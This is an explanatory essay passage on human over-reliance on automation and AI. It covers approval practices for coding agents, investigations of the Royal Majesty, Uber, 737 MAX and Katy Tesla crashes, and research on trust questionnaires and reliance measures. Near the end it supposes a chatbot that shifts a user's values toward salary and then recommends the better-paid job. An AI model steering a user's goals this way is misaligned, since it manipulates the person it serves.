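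Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read its figures. Claude Code is more useful to customers who can leave it running, and the company published the August results while announcing that Claude Code would stop asking for approval of each action by default on most subscription plans. In February it had argued against rules requiring people to approve every action, saying that experienced users supervise in other ways. In August it argued that people who do approve every action often do so by reflex. Those claims are compatible, but both support giving the agent more freedom, and outsiders can't check them against the raw logs. Mitchell had also already taken a position, arguing in a 2025 paper with other colleagues that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

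A fairer test would be to plant a known error in the ordinary work of both new and experienced users, on projects they care about, and compare how many in each group catch it. Mitchell and colleagues, like Neely, recommend planting such errors routinely, so that an organisation can give people a break or retrain them when they start to miss the errors. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to score well. Programmers could learn to spot the planted errors without reading anything else more carefully, much as the Tesla drivers learned when to nudge the wheel.

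## Accident investigations

An accident investigation starts from a known failure, whereas usage logs seldom show whether a machine was right. Investigators can therefore compare recordings of what the machine did and displayed with what people say they saw, and can often identify a message that would have prevented the accident. They have more difficulty establishing what the people involved believed, because the main evidence is usually those people's later testimony.

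### The Royal Majesty's silent alarm

The Royal Majesty's autopilot followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current, using positions from the satellite receiver. When the antenna cable came loose, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for drift. An east-northeasterly wind then pushed the ship off course. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour but eventually reached 17 nautical miles.

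The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp, and its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", for a lost satellite solution and dead reckoning, for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where officers kept watch, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The watch officers knew what the letters meant and copied positions from the same screen every hour, but they told the NTSB that they had not seen the letters before the grounding.

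The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so this warning reached no one. STN Atlas expected a receiver with no satellite signal to send empty fields or stop transmitting. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to check the mark.

The bridge also had a loud alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. It had usually gone off during earlier spells of poor reception, so the officers had reason to take its silence as a sign that the positions were good. Once the cable came loose, however, both positions were calculated by dead reckoning from the same speed and heading, so they agreed no matter how far the ship drifted. The officers' hourly plots on the paper chart didn't show the drift either, because they used the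 receiver's positions.

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the ship's true position when it grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00, about five hours before the grounding, and found them roughly a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap at 17:00 should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

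The officers also had evidence from outside the ship. The captain asked the chief officer three times about the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy, but he could not confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer took over at 20:00 and did nothing when lookouts reported red lights soon after 20:30. He never found the next buoy, but he told the captain he had seen it, because the receiver showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed it. When a lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, the second officer again did nothing.

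The captain did not check the position himself, partly because his officers had reported both buoys. The second report was based on the display and repeated the machine's error, but he had no way of knowing that it was not independent confirmation.

The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It suggested that three and a half years of reliable satellite positions might have convinced them that they didn't need a second source. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing "a faultlessly functioning system", much as Bainbridge had argued a decade earlier.

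More vigilant officers could have prevented the grounding, but so could better equipment. The NTSB recommended that STN Atlas design its systems to compare positions from independent receivers, and that Raytheon's alarms continue until someone silences them. Somebody had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded.

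### One operator in a test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

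| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, outside the path | Continued at about 45 mph |
| 2.6 | A bicycle outside the path | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
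| 0.2 | A bicycle in the path | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The system detected the woman early but could not predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay so that a false detection would not make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

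The driver was looking down at the time of the crash. Camera footage showed that she had spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes of driving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone streamed a video throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no sign of this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

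An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late, because a driver who took one second to react would have had only 0.2 seconds left to brake. Volvo's own collision warning might have come early enough, but Uber's system switched off the warning whenever the system was driving the car. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully one second later would have had about 28 metres in which to stop and needed about 21 metres.

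Uber's system also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. In simulations that assumed the sensors worked perfectly, the braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, even without any response from the driver. Uber had disabled both features because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

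An alert that the system could not classify an object consistently would have given the operator more time, since the classification began changing more than five seconds before impact. But such an alert might also sound for many harmless objects on an urban street, and operators could learn to ignore it. Designers would have to choose a threshold for it, as with any other alarm.

Uber had also reduced its human safeguards about five months before the crash, when it began testing with one operator in each car instead of two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the footage. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of operators, inadequate risk assessment and failure to address complacency among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that raise an alert if the driver looks away for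 several seconds.

The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She was monitoring less than the risk warranted, but this does not prove that she overestimated the car. She had supervised this route 73 times in autonomous mode and may have come to expect no trouble. Alternatively, she may have known that the car could fail and watched the video anyway because the job was dull. Better information about the car's limits would help an operator who expects no trouble more than one who is bored, while closer supervision of operators could help in both cases.

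### Pilots who had not been told

The crew of the Royal Majesty and the operator in the Uber car could have prevented their accidents by watching more carefully, but inattention does not explain the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so repeatedly on this flight because a faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the wings met the air.

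Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, which depended on a single sensor, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The final report from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the missing information "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems", as quoted by The Independent. The report also criticised the airline's maintenance.

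These pilots were struggling against MCAS and did not know it existed, so they were not over-relying on it. They were not told before the flight that the aircraft could act in this way, or during it that MCAS was acting on a doubtful reading. Comparing the 737's two sensors could have exposed the fault, much as comparing satellite and radio positions could have done on the Royal Majesty.

The design process placed misplaced confidence in how pilots would respond. Boeing followed official US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the crews in both MAX crashes "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", referring to the Federal Aviation Administration, which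 certifies US aircraft. He pointed out that the pilots had faced several alarms and alerts at once.

A wrong assumption about how people will respond can invalidate an otherwise accurate safety calculation. Suppose designers expect crews to recover from 999 of every 1,000 false activations, but crews actually recover from only half. The risk of a crash is then 500 times the designers' estimate, even if they know exactly how often the sensor will fail. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this error is closer to abuse by designers than to misuse by an operator.

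The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) makes recommendations to the FAA and does not analyse the pilots' actions. Pilots' lack of information explains less of the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, because Boeing had by then sent airlines instructions for dealing with this kind of failure. Even so, a pilot who has read about a failure may struggle to recognise it when several alarms go off at once.

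### Who was driving in Katy?

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight where the street ended and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Tesla responded that he had overridden it.

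According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires constant supervision. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The findings date from July, when the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

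If these findings hold up, the crash was not a case of over-reliance on the car's driving, because its speed came from the driver pressing the pedal. But they do not establish what the driver believed. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out while using the system, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Those earlier searches may show what he thought of the car's driving style, but not who he thought was in control when it crashed. If he was unconscious, no display could have informed him of that.

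The legal proceedings are another reason to treat each side's account with caution. Police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge, and the woman's family sued both him and Tesla, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

The case also shows why "on" can be a poor description of a system that shares control with the driver. A driver can engage the software and still set the car's speed with the accelerator. A useful display would therefore have to show whether the driver or the software controls the steering, which of them controls the speed, and whether the car will still brake for an obstacle. Nobody can tell whether such a display would have made a difference in Katy without knowing what the driver saw or understood.

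### Warnings in fog, and a strike under investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a separate inquiry into Teslas in 2024 after crashes in fog or other poor visibility in which Full Self-Driving had not alerted drivers to take over. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reports that the agency escalated the inquiry, which covers 3.2 million cars, in March 2026. In July the Associated Press said the inquiry was at the "engineering analysis" stage, which could lead to a recall.

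If the regulator confirms the problem, it will resemble the one on the Royal Majesty, where the machine lost information it needed and kept operating without an effective warning. Long experience of the car would do little to protect a driver. Someone who has driven it 100 times in clear weather and never in fog may have learned a lot about its average performance but almost nothing about its performance in fog.

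In another disputed case, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the role of AI cannot be judged until an investigation is published.

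US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human decision would not rule out over-reliance, since a person can approve a machine's wrong recommendation. To establish whether that happened, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what it displayed and what else the person could have checked.

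### Judging with hindsight

Once people know how an accident ended, the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time. The Royal Majesty's chief officer saw a radar target at the expected time, bearing and distance. This was real evidence that the ship was on course, even though the match turned out to be a coincidence.

A calculation with made-up figures gives a fairer test of the second officer's decisions. Suppose that before any warning signs, the chance that the satellite position was badly wrong was 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the radar misses a buoy once in 20 times when the ship is on track, but always misses it when the ship is far off course. Failing to find the buoy would by itself have raised the chance of a serious error to only about 0.2%, so the officer could reasonably have believed that the ship was probably on course.

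Even so, the missing buoy alone was reason enough to check. A 0.2% chance of a grounding that loses about $7 million is an average loss of about $14,000, while comparing two receivers takes a few minutes. The case for checking was much stronger because the lookouts had already reported red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. If such a sighting happens once in 1,000 times on the correct course and always on the wrong one, the lights and the missing buoy together put the chance of a serious error at about 67%.

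When there is only one weak warning sign, hindsight distorts judgements of what people should have believed more than judgements of what they should have done. Hindsight can also make a message the system did not send seem easier to design than it would have been. In the Tempe crash, investigators knew that the changing classifications concerned a pedestrian about to be hit. A designer would have had to write a rule that worked for every object on every street, without knowing which ones would matter.

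### The trips nobody investigates

An investigation of one accident cannot show how often the same behaviour ends safely. The Tempe investigation is a partial exception, because the NTSB reports that Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. It also found 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode across all the company's sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

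Even these figures do not show how often other operators looked away. If most of them spent a third of each trip looking down, the fatal trip was unusual mainly because a pedestrian crossed while the operator was doing so, and the job needed redesigning. Uber had more reason to focus on individual conduct if almost no other operators looked down that much. The company could have used its camera footage to find out, just as recordings of Tesla and Volvo drivers showed how often ordinary motorists looked away.

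National crash records lack a similar comparison. The Associated Press counts 46 special NHTSA investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology over the past decade. That count can't be converted to a crash rate without the distance driven with the systems on, and it includes only crashes that regulators chose for special investigation. Three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving reported as engaged came to light in November 2026. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, say that redactions in the federal records raise questions about what the public can learn from them. As the Katy crash shows, a report that the system was engaged also doesn't establish who was controlling the car's speed.

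Harm from leaving a machine unused is even harder to find. If a doctor leaves an AI stethoscope in a drawer and misses a patient's heart failure, the result looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, and nobody investigates the unused stethoscope. Investigators find such harm mainly when something else has prompted an inquiry. The Royal Majesty and Uber accidents are well-known examples of over-reliance, but in each, people had also left unused a second machine that could have prevented the harm. The Royal Majesty's second officer did not consult a working radio navigation system, and Uber's system had switched off the car's emergency brakes.

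## Questionnaires about trust, and whether they match behaviour

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine while they are still using it, whereas accident investigators have to work out afterwards what an operator believed. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The answers can reveal attitudes that behaviour hides, such as the distrust of a worker who has to use a machine. But they help to predict over-reliance only if people who report more trust also rely more on the machine.

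### Asking people how much they trust a machine

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven items express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". People rate each item from 1 to 7. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

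Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then rated them. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score. A single score can hide the difference between someone who both trusts a system and is wary of it and someone who has no opinion. The first person might answer 5 to every item and score 4.2, while the second might answer 4 throughout and score 4.0. The first person may use the system and check its output, which is often the best policy. Some of the split between trust and distrust may come from the wording, because some people tend to agree with any statement.

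Researchers also often change the items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". According to another estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications do this, and few then check that the scale still works.

An average trust score also combines beliefs about a machine's performance, process and purpose, which few researchers analyse separately, according to Wischnewski and colleagues. In one experiment they review, attempts to repair trust after an error made a robot seem more honest and well-meaning but no more able. The average could therefore rise after an apology even if nobody thought the robot more capable.

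Twelve items take too long to answer during a task, so researchers often ask for a single rating. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests "Do you trust the machine's outputs?" as part of a minimal scale. A repeated rating can track changes in trust, but it doesn't show what the trust is based on. A driver who trusts a car's steering on a clear motorway but not in heavy rain has to combine the two in one number. Stopping to give a rating may also make people think about errors they would otherwise have ignored.

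Some newer scales are more specific, including one for trust in automated driving in a particular situation. Specific questions are easier to answer accurately, but the results are harder to compare across machines. A specific scale can also measure trust in the wrong thing. *Metrics for Explainable AI* describes a scale for trust in medical instruments with items that were about the health care provider instead.

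### What drivers believe about partial automation

In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems. The table gives the results, which Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) reported in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*.

| System | Users surveyed | Allows long hands-free driving | Comfortable treating it as self-driving |
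|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | Yes | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | No | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | No | 12% |

"Self-driving" is ambiguous, and a Super Cruise user might mean only that they take their hands off the wheel, as the system allows. But a summary of the original report (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) describes the same figures as the percentages of people who were comfortable not having to watch the road, which no system in the survey allowed.

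The margins of error are about seven percentage points for Super Cruise and Autopilot and about five for ProPILOT Assist, so chance can't explain ProPILOT's much lower figure. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing contributed. Advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name "Autopilot" implies more than the system can do. But most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, compared with about half of ProPILOT owners, and people who want to take their hands off the wheel may choose a car that lets them.

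Drivers' accounts of events are less reliable than their accounts of their own attitudes. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. This usually means the driver ignored warnings, but some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Most drivers who had received attention reminders said the reminders made them feel safer. That is compatible with the recordings of Tesla drivers who learned how long they could leave a reminder unanswered, because a driver may feel safe looking away if they expect the car to alert them.

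General surveys include many people who have never used the technology. J.D. Power (2026) questioned 2,898 US vehicle owners online. Pavlov (2026), in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports that 58% correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, while the survey's confidence index had not changed. The index measures confidence but not how well the cars drive, so this result doesn't establish that people trust self-driving cars too little.

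The answers also depend on who bears the risk. Of the items in J.D. Power's survey, people were most comfortable with self-driving commercial vehicles transporting goods. Yet only 16% of people were comfortable sharing the road with fully automated semi-trucks. Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, and a parcel's owner has much less to lose than a driver in the next lane.

### Does stated trust predict reliance?

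In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected correlations from experiments between people's stated trust in a machine and how much they used or followed it. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance between people.

Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments. With so few people, the true correlation could be anything from slightly negative to almost perfect.

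Stated trust was more closely related to how often people looked at the machine. The average correlation was −0.31, so people who said they trusted the machine more tended to look at it less often. That average excludes one study that measured clicks instead of eye movements, and it is based on only 41 people.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also covers experiments that varied a machine's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A company that judged a product improvement by trust ratings could therefore overestimate how much users' behaviour would change.

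*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in a 1994 experiment. Information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

More specific questions may predict behaviour better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. That accounts for only 18% of the variation, though this is far more than Patton's average. *When To Seek Help* (2024) found that reliance rose with trust, but it measured both by questionnaire, so the result could come from people wanting their answers to seem consistent rather than from any difference in behaviour.

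*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and how often people accepted an AI's help. The researchers pooled everyone's interactions, grouped them by the person's latest trust rating and compared the groups' averages. Averaging hides most of the variation between people and between decisions.

Suppose people accept 40% of recommendations when they rate their trust at 0 out of 10, and 2 percentage points more for each extra point of trust, up to 60%. The average acceptance rate rises in a straight line with trust, so the correlation between the two is 1. But if all the ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and single decisions is only about 0.13. Trust would reliably change the chance of acceptance but would poorly predict any single decision.

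In *Adjust for Trust*, higher trust went with more over-reliance and less under-reliance. Trust therefore seems to reflect people's general willingness to accept advice more than their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Self-confidence explains part of the gap between trust and use. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves, as Lee and Moray's second equation predicts. Personality and culture may also matter. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that researchers at Tufts University designed to test this, but does not yet report results.

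They plan to have about 100 Americans sort shapes on a conveyor belt with a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its share in time. Participants will choose how much of the work to give the robot and regularly rate their trust in it and in themselves. They will also answer questions about cultural norms, faith in technology, and their general tendency to trust people and machines.

The best share of work to delegate need not match the robot's capability, even though expressing both as percentages makes them easy to compare. The game sets the belt's speed so that each person can sort 80% of the pieces alone. Suppose a person sorts every piece they keep, up to that limit, and the robot's capability is also 80%. The team then sorts 96 of every 100 pieces if the person gives the robot 20% of them, but only 84 if the person gives it 80% to match its capability.

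### Telling selective reliance from willingness to agree

A rise in trust is an improvement only if the system is capable enough to justify it. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that tested whether an explanation raised trust but did not measure what the system could do. Only two of the 96 papers they kept were about medicine, partly because many medical studies tried to raise trust regardless of the system's capability.

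Varying the machine's accuracy helps to test whether people's trust matches it. However, a correlation between trust and accuracy measures resolution (whether trust rises and falls with accuracy), not calibration (whether trust is at the right level). The correlation can be perfect even for someone who underestimates the accuracy of every aid. Comparing people's reliance with the best policy avoids this problem, although reliance depends on workload as well as trust.

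Many studies of AI advice count how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. As the earlier example of 100 recommendations showed, a random accepter and a perfect judge can have the same rate of agreement. Raees and Papangelis found that recent studies increasingly use two other measures, which require participants to answer once before they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them, which in plain words are:

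- relative AI reliance = the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right
- relative self-reliance = the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, while an AI gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 questions. The AI will be right on 32 of these and the person on 12.

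| Person | Answers switched | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Always switches | 44 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Switches at random | 27 | 61% | 39% | 72 |
| Switches selectively | 27 | 75% | 75% | 81 |

The random and selective switchers change the same number of answers, so a count of switches can't distinguish them. Neither measure is enough by itself, because anyone can score 100% on one of them by always switching or never switching. For someone who switches at random, the two scores add up to 100% on average. A higher total is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad.

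Both measures ignore the eight questions that the person and the AI both get wrong. The selective switcher gives up 3 of 12 right answers (25%) for the AI's wrong ones. But they end up with the AI's wrong answer on 11 of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, so the older measure of over-reliance gives 55%. The 25% measures how often the AI misled them, while the 55% also includes errors they would have made anyway.

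A combined score can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode 38% of wrong advice with explanations and 40% without them, which was not a significant difference, so the whole gain could have come from people being more willing to agree with the advice.

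Asking people for their own answer first also changes the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. It makes people think about the problem and gives them a position to defend, which could reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. It was one of the three designs that together reduced over-reliance in the experiment on ingredients for meals. In everyday use, the system often answers first. In the trial with data analysts, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

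Researchers could instead randomly assign some people to answer alone and others to see the advice from the start. The difference between the groups would show the advice's average effect in more natural conditions. But researchers couldn't tell whether a particular person had changed their mind or already agreed with the AI.

### Should calibrated trust be the goal?

John Lee helped to make calibration central to research on trust, but Chiou and Lee (2023) now argue in *Trusting Automation* that designers should aim for machines that respond to the people they work with, rather than for maximum or calibrated trust. As machines become more capable, people and machines increasingly influence each other, and resolving conflicts between their goals may matter more than reliability.

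A nurse may know that a hospital robot completes 95% of its deliveries, but knowing this won't help a patient who urgently needs a drug if the robot can't interrupt its round.

People also need calibrated trust in a machine's responsiveness, because a nurse who wrongly expects the robot to change course will waste time waiting for it. Responsiveness can even make advice less useful, as it did when a language model's supposedly independent analyses repeated diagnoses that clinicians had already entered. Calibration can also involve the machine adapting to the person. Wischnewski and colleagues recommend systems that adjust to each user's trust, such as the drone that showed a cue when someone seemed to trust it too much. Responsiveness therefore looks more like an addition to calibrated trust than a replacement for it.

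*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, published in October 2026, objects that many decisions have no correct answer against which to calibrate trust. It gives the example of a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was justified in trusting the AI's answer, but the answer did not settle whether to take the shorter path, wait or turn back. The paper accepts that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but argues that AI should also help people decide what their goals are and how to choose between options.

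One reply is to define good reliance more precisely with statistical decision theory, but the paper argues that this works only when people already know their goals and options. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity is a stronger reply. The hiker could trust the AI to compare distances without trusting it to choose a safe route. Many open-ended decisions have parts that people can check. The data analysts, for example, could verify an agent's arithmetic even though they could not settle by calculation whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar.

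This reply works less well for personal and moral advice, which, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, may have no single correct answer. It also doesn't address the problem that an AI can change what its user wants. If a chatbot persuades someone to value salary over free time and then recommends the better-paid job, the advice will seem right by a standard the chatbot helped set.
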